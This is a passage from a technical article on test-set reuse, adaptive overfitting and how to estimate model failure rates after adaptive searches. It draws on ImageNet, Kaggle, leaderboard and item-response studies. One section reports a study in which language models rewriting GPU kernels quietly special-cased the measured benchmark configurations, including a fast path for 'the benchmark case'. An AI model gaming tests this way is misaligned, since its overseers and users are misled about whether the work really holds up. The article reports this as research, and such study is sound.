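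Harder images would also explain why better models lost less accuracy, since a model near 100% has less room to fall. Recht and colleagues illustrate this by assigning each classifier a skill and each image a difficulty, with the chance of a correct answer depending on the difference between the two. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely, with the falls from 98.4% to 95.5% and from 85.6% to 73.1% both about 0.45 standard deviations. On ImageNet, the fall is 0.36 for the model that led on the original test set and 0.32 for AlexNet. The difference is about 1.5 points of accuracy, so newer ImageNet models may have overfitted a little more than older ones.

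The experiment can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount, because the models would still rank in the same order. Checking for it would require new images drawn at random from exactly the same pool as the old ones.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions come close to that design. Kaggle splits each test set, usually at random, into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples are in which part, and they see only their public scores until the deadline. If the split is random, neither part is systematically harder, so a gap between the two scores comes from overfitting and chance.

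Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the largest had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. Its public and private scores agreed closely, even among the top 10% of submissions. On yes-or-no labels, a majority-vote attack with that many submissions would have gained about 12 percentage points.

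A speech recognition competition had 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public test examples, a ratio that carries a much higher risk of overfitting. Yet the top submissions' public and private scores differed by only about a point, and the private scores were higher. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the top submissions' public scores were about a point higher than their private scores.

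The overfitting was small but probably not zero. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those they saw. Improbably large gaps were more common among the top submissions than among teams' first attempts, as expected if teams had adapted slightly to the public scores. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, even though many teams use the same software and make similar errors.

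Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger average gaps. One had a split that wasn't properly random, another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gaps to faults in the competitions rather than to adaptive overfitting, and suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. But theory predicts the most overfitting on small test sets, so their reassuring result applies mainly to large ones.

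The Kaggle study deliberately excluded changes in rank. Chance alone can reorder hundreds of submissions on the private data when their scores are within a fraction of a point of each other. The two studies therefore support different uses of a reused test set. The ImageNet results suggest that it can still rank clearly different models even if their accuracies don't carry over to new images. The Kaggle results suggest that accuracies carry over to new examples from the same source, but they don't show whether the top submission is really the best.

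### Why ordinary reuse does little damage

One explanation is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm does by design. Other researchers have proposed four other explanations, each with its own assumptions.

**Similar models make similar errors.** The majority-vote attack needs hundreds of classifiers with unrelated errors, but real models' errors overlap much more. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. When one model gets a lucky score, a similar model tends to be lucky on the same images, so testing both risks less overfitting than testing two unrelated models.

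By the usual calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to score 257,397 models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, if developers choose the models in advance. Accounting for similarity between the models raises this number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also prove a guarantee for developers who adapt their models to earlier scores, but it requires similarity among all the models that developers might have submitted after different scores, which can't be established from the models they did submit. Mania and colleagues found 97.5% agreement among models from an automated search, so adaptive choice doesn't necessarily make models less alike.

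**Many possible labels make overfitting harder.** Feldman and colleagues proved this, but the protection is weaker for an analyst with a good model, who can often narrow a hard image down to two plausible labels. The number of labels also can't explain all the Kaggle results. Forty of the 120 competitions used AUC, a score normally used for yes-or-no predictions, and most of those showed little sign of overfitting too.

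**Analysts aren't adversaries.** *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies analysts who make only limited use of past results, for instance because they rely mainly on recent ones. Its error bounds range from the bound for queries fixed in advance, when the limit is tight, to the worst-case bound, when it is loose. An analyst who forgets old scores couldn't carry out the majority-vote attack, because its last step combines all of them. Limited use of past results is a plausible assumption for people, but a program that keeps a full log can use every result.

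**Successful strategies have short descriptions.** In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) ask how much information an expert referee would need to reconstruct a model if the referee knew nothing discovered since the test set was created. If *b* bits are enough, there are at most 2^*b* models to consider, and the formula for queries fixed in advance applies to all of them at once. With 50,000 test examples and a 300-bit description, the measured accuracy is within about 4.6 points of the true one, with 95% confidence, however many models the developers tried.

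The referee must not know what the field learned after the test set was created, because that knowledge may come from the test set. If researchers adopted a training method because it did well on ImageNet, the description has to explain that method in full.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this last explanation with AI agents that do machine learning research. Nobody can make a human researcher forget a test set, but a fresh agent knows nothing of an earlier run beyond what its prompt contains. They used Claude Opus agents on eight datasets covering tables, images, text and other tasks. A validation set played the part of the reused test set, and the agents never saw a separate holdout. Each experiment ran as follows:

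1. An explorer agent trained a model, saw its validation score, and tried to improve it, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Whenever the explorer set a new record, a compressor agent read its logs and described the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. A reproducer agent received only this description and the training data, and trained a model from them.
4. The researchers compared the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

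At 38 of 41 records, the reproducer with a 32-token prompt came within 5% (relative) of the explorer's score or beat it. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets. One language-model strategy with about 30 non-default settings performed just as well after the compressor cut it to 16 tokens, but clearly worse at 8.

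The 5% allowance is generous. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, reproducers with a blank prompt reached 91.1%, which is within 5% of the 94.3% reached by the final model in a separate SST-2 experiment, described below. The results on gene-expression data are more convincing because blank prompts reached 61.8%, compared with 74.9% for the final model, and all four 32-token prompts passed.

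The number of possible prompts limits how far a reproducer's model can overfit. For prompts of at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, with *n* validation examples, the error is at most

√(((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/β)) / (2*n*)),

except with probability β. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and β = 0.05, this is about 6 points for 50,000 examples and 20 points for 5,000. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens and the compressor uses only a tiny fraction of them. It also covers only the reproducer's model. The explorer's own model could still have overfitted, although a close match makes this less likely.

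In a second experiment, the explorer received only one bit of feedback after each submission, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, its holdout results were as good as or slightly better than those of explorers that saw full scores, so the agents evidently didn't need the exact numbers to find good strategies.

This restriction gives a much tighter guarantee, and it applies to the explorer's own model. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall in any of the remaining 49 places, so there are about 14 million possible histories, and fewer than 24 bits can identify one. With 5,000 validation examples, the error at the seventh improvement is at most 4.7 points, and a sharper calculation for accurate models reduces this to about 2.5. On the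 five classification datasets, the actual gaps between validation and holdout ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers that their only goal was to maximise the validation score, gave them the validation examples and labels, and made some validation sets much smaller. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was now more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38, and at 6 of the other 64.

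Checking whether results could be reproduced therefore caught all the severe overfitting, with few false alarms. This overfitting was easy to catch because the explorers had trained their models on the validation examples, which the reproducers didn't have. Gains of a point or two from many rounds of tuning would fall within the 5% allowance, so the check would miss them. Bertran and colleagues say they didn't try to model every subtle form of overuse, and they can't fully rule out that the agents remembered parts of these public datasets from their original training.

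### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder explanation depends on new records being rare. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* by Allouah and Duchi (2026) examines leaderboards that report several scores and let users choose how to weight them. For example, three models might have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The first is best if only the first task matters, the second if both matter equally, and the third if only the second task matters. Each model sets a record under some weighting, so the leaderboard reveals something about the test set each time.

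The number of models that can take the lead in this way, each by a fixed margin, grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so about log *k* criteria are enough for all *k* submissions to set records. Allouah and Duchi prove that, with that many criteria, the test set must grow in proportion to √*k* to keep the best scores accurate, as it must for a mechanism that answers every query. With a fixed number of criteria, it must grow only with log *k*. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by about 32.

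Publishing only the winner's name under each weighting doesn't avoid the √*k* growth. Restricting the weightings helps more, because if users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the same growth requires about *k* criteria rather than log *k*.

They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. An attacker chose two models with different strengths and submitted thousands of "routers", each of which randomly picked one of the two models for each question. The attacker kept the routers that scored well on the reused questions and combined them by majority vote. On fresh questions, the combined router is no better than a random choice between the two models.

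The attacker got one of two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard published a result only when it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it published a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A *false winner* is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The table gives the share of 250 trials that ended with a false winner:

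| Benchmark | Pareto feedback | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

A single score still produced false winners about half the time. This leaderboard published every new record, however small the improvement, whereas the Ladder's guarantee depends on requiring a minimum improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% for a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% for Pareto feedback. Requiring a larger improvement reduces false winners further but can also hide real improvements.

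These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. But their results mean that the evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle, where one score determined the ranking, may not apply to benchmarks that report many scores.

### Search loops that specialise without instructions

Automated development can overfit even when nobody intends it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) used three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, to speed up small programs for graphics chips. In each round, a model rewrote the current program, and the test software checked and timed the new version on a few configurations, such as different problem sizes. The new version replaced the old one if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program on a configuration not used in the search.

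Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 (30%) did not keep the gain on the new configuration. Twelve of the 16 were slower than the original program or gave wrong results. Nobody had told the models to exploit the benchmark, and their instructions were to write code that worked in general.

Gallego read the code to find out why. In nine of the 16 cases, the model had tuned the program for the measured configurations and neglected the rest, usually by checking which configuration was running. One program by Opus 4.7 had a fast path for what the model called "the benchmark case". It ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but only 0.90 times as fast on the new one. Two other programs gave wrong results in code the search had never run, and three used methods suited only to the measured data or sizes. The remaining two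 were real improvements but gave no gain on the new configuration because it had already reached the hardware's limit.

The 30% also leaves out some specialised programs. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning programs passed because they contained special code for it. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, the code that depended on them disappeared. One model's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the held-out configuration with the disclosure, but only 0.68 times without it.

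The result conflicts with the Kaggle evidence less than it appears to, because Kaggle's large competitions had thousands of test examples, while a typical search here used about three configurations, and the programs could read which configuration they were running on. Gallego calculates that even ten rounds of one-bit feedback would require about 530 randomly drawn configurations to keep the error within a tenth of the scoring range. The searches returned much more than one bit per round.

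The held-out configurations were also chosen to differ from the measured ones, for example in the kind of arithmetic they used, so some of the losses may reflect a harder or different test, as with the new ImageNet images. The 30% is a rough figure because the study used one type of chip and mostly one search per model and task. The code that checks for particular configurations is stronger evidence of specialisation than the percentage.

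### What changes when someone searches for failures

A deliberate search for failures lacks most of the conditions that kept overfitting mild on ImageNet and Kaggle. A competition score averages thousands of answers, so luck changes it only slightly, whereas a builder who probes one model often decides whether to keep an item after seeing a single answer. The builder also wants extreme results, keeps every failure instead of only the latest record, and may receive detailed feedback, such as the scores and explanations in Lee and colleagues' search for hallucinations. Such a search is closer to the majority-vote attack than to the behaviour of Zrnic and Hardt's natural analysts.

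Similarity between models also protects less against overfitting when a builder probes one model to make a test suite. Similar classifiers tend to get lucky on the same images, so testing another one adds few new chances to overfit. But a builder usually wants varied items, and each new item is another chance to record an accidental failure. Having 1,000 possible labels also makes overfitting harder, but most judges record only a pass or a fail, so the builder doesn't have that protection.

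Short descriptions can still help if the builder's claim is about a topic rather than a list of items. A few words can describe a kind of image that a classifier misreads. When Gao and colleagues collected new images to fit such descriptions, the classifier still failed far more often than usual. No 32-token prompt could specify the 300 particular questions in the medicine team's benchmark. A weakness that a new writer can reproduce from a short description is therefore much less likely than the exact score on the saved items to be an accident of the search.

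## What the query bounds imply when the model is what is probed

The bounds for reused test sets assume that the items are fixed and the models are chosen adaptively, but a builder who probes one model chooses the items adaptively for a fixed model. How much of the theory applies depends on whether the builder wants to know how often that model fails or how often models in general do.

### The source model's own failure rate

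A builder who queries a model can use a new item each time, so the search doesn't make a sample less reliable the way reusing a fixed test set does. The model's failure rate remains just as easy to measure, however many queries the builder makes.

The suite's score is still wrong, but the error comes from how the test cases were selected. Cohen and colleagues explain that classical statistics requires a hypothesis to be independent of the data used to test it. People who reuse a test set break this rule by designing models after learning about the data, while a suite builder chooses the data after learning about the model. A fresh random sample from the base distribution would again be independent of the model.

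If the medicine team finishes its search and then draws new questions at random from the logs, the search does not affect which questions are drawn. The chance of failure on each draw is therefore the base failure rate, and the formula for a single query fixed in advance applies. About 740 new questions are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of how many queries the search used.

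If the search has pointed to 50 weak topics, the team can also measure the failure rate on each one. By the same formula, keeping all 50 estimates within 5 points takes about 1,520 fresh questions per topic.

The model has to stay the same while this happens. If the team edits the chatbot in response to the fresh results and scores it again on the same questions, it is choosing models against a fixed test set, so the bounds for reused test sets apply. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the search itself may have changed it, in which case the fresh draw measures the changed version.

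*Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer, 2022) notes that analysts reuse data because new data may be too expensive or impossible to get. A model's answers are usually cheap, but representative questions may be expensive. An outside researcher with 500 real questions and no access to the chatbot's logs may have to reuse those questions for every new version.

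### Treating models as the sample

A claim about models in general requires a population of models. Statistical methods for evaluations usually leave this out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), for example, treats the models as fixed and the questions as random. Swapping these roles gives an analogy with the query game:

| | Reused test set | Items tried on several models |
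|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Test items | Models |
| Query | A model | An item |
| Measured rate | Share of sampled items the model fails | Share of sampled models that fail the item |
| True rate | The model's base failure rate | Share of the whole population of models that fail the item |

A builder who probes one source model has a sample of one, so the measured failure rate for each item is either 0% or 100%. In a suite of that model's failures, every item shows a 100% failure rate, whether one model in a thousand fails it or every model does.

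Probing five models is better than probing one, but not by much. Suppose a builder has 10,000 candidate items, and half of all models fail each item, independently of one another. If the builder draws five models at random, all five have a 1 in 32 chance of failing a given item. About 312 items would then look as though every model fails them.

The formula for queries fixed in advance, with models in place of test points, gives a number of models sufficient to prevent this. For *k* = 10,000 items, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, it gives 12.9/0.02, or about 645 independent models. The guarantee covers all the items at once, so the builder can select from them by any rule. With five models, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error by 20,000 × exp(−0.1), or about 18,100, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

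The table gives the margin of error that the formula guarantees with 95% confidence:

| Independent models | One item | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 points | No guarantee |
| 30 | 25 points | 46 points |
| 185 | 10 points | 19 points |
| 645 | 5 points | 10 points |

These numbers come from applying standard bounds with the roles of models and items swapped, not from a published theorem about test suites. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives the same argument for ordinary data.

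Failures found with fewer than 645 models may still transfer well, because 645 is the number that suffices in the worst case. If all models failed exactly the same items, one model would be enough. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) reports that tasks tuned to a chosen difficulty for o4-mini were also usable for testing other models, although their difficulty varied with the new model's ability. The formula gives no guarantee to a builder with five models, who has to measure transfer directly.

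The calculation also assumes that the builder wrote all 10,000 items before any model answered. A builder who rewrites items after seeing answers could end up with an item that was never on the list. One remedy is to count every item the builder could have written. If prompts have at most 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and the scoring rule is fixed, the same formula gives about 19,000 models.

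Huh describes a mechanism that answers adaptive queries with far less data, but it requires a known source of random examples that roughly covers the population. For language models, each example would be a separately trained model.

### How shared patterns reduce the number

The closest published mathematics comes from learning theory. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) studies how to shrink a set of training examples without losing the information in it. A lemma in its proof, restated for models and items, guarantees that a sample of *d*\*/α² models, up to a constant factor, can estimate the population failure rate of every item to within α, however many items there are.

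The dual VC dimension, *d*\*, measures how varied the patterns of failure are. It is the size of the largest group of models for which every possible split into passes and failures occurs on some item. For a group of three, this requires an item that all three fail, one that none fails, and one for each way that only one or two of them can fail.

Suppose we could rank all models from weakest to strongest, and each model failed every item that any stronger model fails. The stronger of two models would then never fail an item that the weaker one passes, so *d*\* would be 1. In this case, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about estimating distributions, implies that about 185 models are enough for a margin of 10 points on any number of items, the same as for a single item.

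Real models aren't ordered this neatly. In Khairy and colleagues' study of meeting assistants, GPT-4.1 gave acceptable answers to nearly half of the questions that the stronger GPT-5.2-chat had failed. A weaker assumption is that failures depend on a weighted sum of *r* abilities, with weights that differ between items. Moran and Yehudayoff note that *d*\* is then at most *r*, so the required number of models depends on how many abilities matter.

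Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, makes assumptions of this kind. It jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the test-takers are models, and the uncertainty about the items falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of models. Halving it therefore takes four times as many models, as in the table above. Using the probabilities that models assign to answers, instead of only whether the answers were right, gave more precise estimates from the same number of models.

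Such patterns can be strong enough to be useful. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes three 25-item tests, each aimed at one underlying trait. The tests were more accurate than random sets of 25 items on models not used to build the tests. In estimating how readily a model refuses requests, the typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items.

### Models are not independent draws

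Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws, but many models descend from the same ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models with the same architecture, derived from six separately trained base models. If every descendant failed the same items as its ancestor, the 21 models would provide six observations. Even separately trained models can share training data and methods.

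Researchers often summarise this overlap as an effective number of models. If *n* models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of their average error rate is the same as for

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to models that decide how two sentences are related, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that choose the better of two responses.

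| Study | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 |

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 for Kohli's correlation. Errors can be correlated even when the models are independent draws, so this limit does not rule out a set of models as informative as 645 independent ones. Suppose 90% of models fail each item in one half of the suite, and 10% fail each item in the other half. Two models drawn at random would have a correlation of 0.64, and the effective number could never exceed 1.6. Yet 645 random models would measure every item's failure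 rate to within 10 percentage points. The correlation comes from differences in item difficulty, which the builder is trying to measure.

In a more extreme example, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives five models an effective number of 1.6, based on how much their answers agreed. By that calculation, five models that were always right would count as one, because their answers would always agree.

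However, item difficulty doesn't fully explain the correlation between models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each item's difficulty for the open models, the correlation between frontier models on one dataset hardly changed, going from 0.465 to 0.467. Frontier models evidently share errors that weaker models don't. Some of these may come from mistakes in the reference answers, which would cause accurate models to be marked wrong on the same items.

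Shared errors increase transfer within the group. If two models have the same base failure rate *p* and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the second model's expected failure rate on a suite of the first one's failures is

*p* + ρ(1 − *p*).

The three frontier models from different companies were wrong on about 8% of items, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If a suite is made from one model's errors, the others should therefore fail about 60% of its items. Three such models provide little more independent information than one, but a builder who cares only about models like these can expect most of the failures to recur.

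The same suite would provide little information about models outside the group. The correlation between a frontier model and an open model was 0.07. Open models were wrong on about 34% of all items, and under the covariance formula for transfer, they would fail only about 43% of the items a typical frontier model gets wrong.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, since Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). Lineage doesn't fully predict which models fail together either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models on ten benchmarks and found that differences in how two models generate text helped predict how rarely they failed together, even after accounting for their inferred lineage.

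### Adaptive queries on correlated data

A separate line of theory concerns how many adaptive queries one can answer accurately from a sample whose points are correlated. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) begins with an example in which one can't accurately answer even a single query fixed in advance. Every point in the sample has the value ½, while the population average could be either ¼ or ¾. Adding points to the sample doesn't help, just as testing 645 copies of one model doesn't show how other models behave.

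One way to make the problem solvable is to limit the correlation. Kontorovich and colleagues measure it by ψ, which is 0 for independent points and describes how much one can learn about a point in a sample from all the others, averaged over positions and taken for the worst sample. They prove that a mechanism that adds noise to its answers needs about as many points as it would with independent data, if we accept an additional error of up to 2ψ.

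This is reassuring when dependence is weak, but not when models come in families. Suppose there are 50 equally common families, and models always enter the sample in pairs from the same family. Anyone who knows every model but one can tell the missing model's family, so ψ is 0.98. The additional error could then be as large as 1.96, so the bound guarantees nothing about a rate between 0 and 1.

Rapoport and colleagues instead allow only queries whose sample average would probably be accurate if the analyst had chosen them without learning anything about the sample. Even then, a mechanism that answers with the sample average plus noise can handle only about *n* adaptive queries, compared with about *n*² for independent data. For 645 points, that is about 645 queries instead of about 416,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

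The proof uses samples with many repeated points, such as 600 points that are really ten points with 60 copies each. One hidden number determines all ten. The attack runs as follows:

1. The analyst sends queries with random values on the possible versions of one point, and 0 everywhere else.
2. After each answer, the analyst updates a score for every version, based on how well its value matches the answer.
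3. The version that is really in the sample eventually gets the highest score, which reveals the hidden number and therefore the whole sample.
4. The analyst submits a query that equals 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere.

For a panel of related models, the last query would be an item that every model on the panel fails and almost every other model passes. The theory lets the analyst ask any query, but a builder can use only items that somebody can write, and there may be no such item. The result therefore doesn't show that a panel of related models will mislead a builder after *n* questions.

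Builders also don't normally use a mechanism that protects the sample. This would require an organiser to hide a panel of models and give builders only approximate failure rates. If the organiser adds noise to each answer, keeping the failure rates on 10,000 adaptively written items accurate to within 10 points takes about 10,000 independent models, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The November 2026 mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues lowers this to about 1,100, which is still far more than the handful a typical builder tests.

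### A population that keeps changing

Even a large panel of independent models would not be a random sample of a population that includes next year's models. Research on shortening benchmarks gives some idea of how much this matters. These methods use older models' answers to choose a few items, then use those items to estimate a new model's score on the full benchmark.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. All relied on similarity between the old and new models, and their performance fell markedly when the new models were stronger. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a stricter test that chose questions using only the weakest 50% or 70% of models, then estimated scores for the strongest 30%. All but one of the methods that used the weaker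 models' answers did worse than averaging the stronger model's results on random questions.

These methods choose items to represent a whole benchmark, not to collect failures, so their errors don't measure how well failures transfer. But the errors do show that relationships between items can change as models improve. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shorter benchmarks, likewise finds that using past answers may help less when new models differ greatly from old ones.

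The size of the problem also varies over time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes predictions for models released half a year later, repeated for several past periods, with errors that differed substantially between periods. A panel that predicted the last generation well may therefore not predict the next one. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a new model's scores were easier to predict when the data included recent releases or a model with very similar results. Builders who want their items to work on new models should therefore keep adding recent models to the panel.

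## How to estimate a failure rate after an adaptive search

At the end of an adaptive search, the medicine team has a list of failures but still doesn't know how often its chatbot fails. It can choose between several follow-up tests, and each one measures something different:

| Follow-up test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Rerun the saved items on the source model | How often the model fails those items, without the luck of the first run |
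| Freeze the program that wrote the items and have it write new ones | The program's yield, meaning the share of its items that the model fails |
| Draw new inputs at random from the base distribution | The base failure rate |
| Weight the search's own results by known sampling probabilities | The base failure rate, often with a large margin of error |
| Run the items on models that had no part in the search | How far the failures transfer |

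In the 10,000-prompt example, a rerun brings the failure rate down from 100% to 33%, but the base failure rate is 3.6%.

To measure yield, the builder has to stop the program from learning by keeping the model that writes the items, its instructions and its record of past failures fixed. The builder then counts every new item, including those the source model passes. In a tool like Petri, where an auditor adapts within a conversation, each whole conversation counts as one item.

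The yield can be far from the base failure rate. In the earlier example of two equally common topics, the base failure rate is 15.5%, but a frozen program that writes 90% of its questions on the weaker topic has a yield of 27.1%. Writing more new questions does not reduce this difference.

A fresh random draw is the simplest way to estimate the base failure rate. If the team draws 1,000 new questions and the true rate is 3.6%, it should see about 36 failures, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The team doesn't have to correct for the search. The other methods are useful when judging answers takes a lot of time or money, when failures are very rare, or when the claim is about other models.

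### Weighting an uneven sample

Importance weighting lets a team test some inputs more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterwards. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of inputs tested, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model failed input *i* and 0 if it passed, and *w*ᵢ is the input's probability in the base distribution divided by its probability of being the team's next choice. An input that the team picks ten times as often as users send it gets a weight of 0.1, so the extra tests cancel out.

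Suppose the team can sort the 10,000 prompts into their three groups and tests 100 random prompts from each:

| Failure probability | Share of ordinary use | Share of the sample | Weight | Expected failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 1/3 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 1/3 | 0.27 | 20 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1/3 | 0.03 | 90 | 2.7 |
| All | 100% | 1 | | 111 | 10.8 |

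The unweighted failure rate is 111/300, or 37%. The weighted rate is 10.8/300, or 3.6%, which is the base failure rate.

Weighting removes the bias, but the precision depends on how the team divides its 300 tests:

| Prompts tested (easy, medium, hard) | Expected failures | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random, ignoring groups | 11 | 1.1 points |
| 100, 100, 100 | 111 | 1.0 points |
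| 209, 84, 7 | 25 | 0.7 points |
| 10, 90, 200 | 198 | 2.9 points |

The division in the third row gives the most precise estimate for this pool. The one in the fourth row resembles a search for failures. It finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate, because it tests only ten of the easy prompts that make up 90% of use. About nine times in ten, none of those ten will fail, and the estimate will be around 2.7%. If one fails, the estimate will be about 11.7%.

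The method works only if every input that occurs in use and might fail has a non-zero chance of selection. If the team never tests an easy prompt, its estimate will settle at 2.7% however large the sample is. The team also has to know the sampling probabilities, or at least the size of each group and the number of random draws from it. It doesn't need to save the inputs that the model passed, because they add nothing to the sum, but it must count them in *n*.

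Free-form editing usually breaks both conditions. When a person rewrites a prompt after reading the model's answer, nobody can say how probable that exact wording was. A language model does assign a probability to each word it writes, but many sequences of edits could produce the same prompt, and each sequence depends on answers and scores that could have come out differently. The base probability of a newly invented prompt is also unknown, and some real questions are ones no editor would ever write. A builder who edits freely can still use a fifth of the budget to test random questions from the logs and estimate the base failure rate from those alone.

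### Active testing

In active testing, a team that can't judge every item in a fixed pool uses earlier results to choose which to judge next. The sampling probabilities change at every step, and each judged item leaves the pool, so a fixed set of weights no longer works.

The correction makes a separate estimate at each step. Suppose the model fails 10 of the 100 questions in a pool, and the team has found six of those failures in its first 20 checks, leaving four among the other 80 questions. The team assigns each remaining question a probability *q* of being drawn next, then draws one. The estimate of the total number of failures is 6 if the model passes that question and 6 + 1/*q* if it fails. Each of the four remaining failures has a chance *q* of adding 1/*q*, so it adds one on average, and the expected estimate is 6 + 4 = 10.

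This works for any probabilities the team chooses, provided that no remaining question has a probability of zero. The team can use everything it has learned so far to choose them. A single step gives a very noisy estimate (a failure drawn with *q* = 0.05 would give 26), so the team averages over all the steps. The result describes the pool, and it estimates the base failure rate only if the pool is a random sample from the base distribution.

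### Methods that find failures and methods that estimate accuracy

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test items on 17 fine-tuned models that classify code. The models' tasks were to recognise whether two pieces of code do the same thing, whether code has a security flaw, and whether it contains shortcuts that will make it hard to maintain. The aim was to find out whether results from earlier studies, which had mostly used image classifiers, also held for code.

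Twelve of the methods use a risk score for each item, such as the model's lack of confidence in its answer, which the team can calculate without knowing the right answer. Each method chose 200 items, and the researchers repeated this 30 times per model. They already had the correct labels for every item, so they could compare each estimate with the model's true accuracy on the full test set. These are some of the results for security flaws, with low confidence as the risk score:

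| Method | Typical error in estimated accuracy | Failures found in 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 3.4 points | 77 |
| KCenterHT | 3.1 points | 76 |
| SUPS | 3.7 points | 83 |
| RHC-S | 12.5 points | 92 |
| DeepEST | 8.5 points | 95 |
| Pivotal sampling | 28.4 points | 60 |

KCenterHT splits the items into groups that cover the whole range of risk scores, samples at random within each group, and weights the results by group size. It was among the most accurate methods on all three tasks, but it found no more failures than random sampling. DeepEST, a form of active testing, moves towards promising items while still exploring at random. It found the most failures here, but its estimates had about two and a half times the error of those from random sampling, even though it corrects for its changing sampling probabilities. It probably tests too few of the low-risk items that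 make up much of the pool, as does the division of 10, 90 and 200 prompts.

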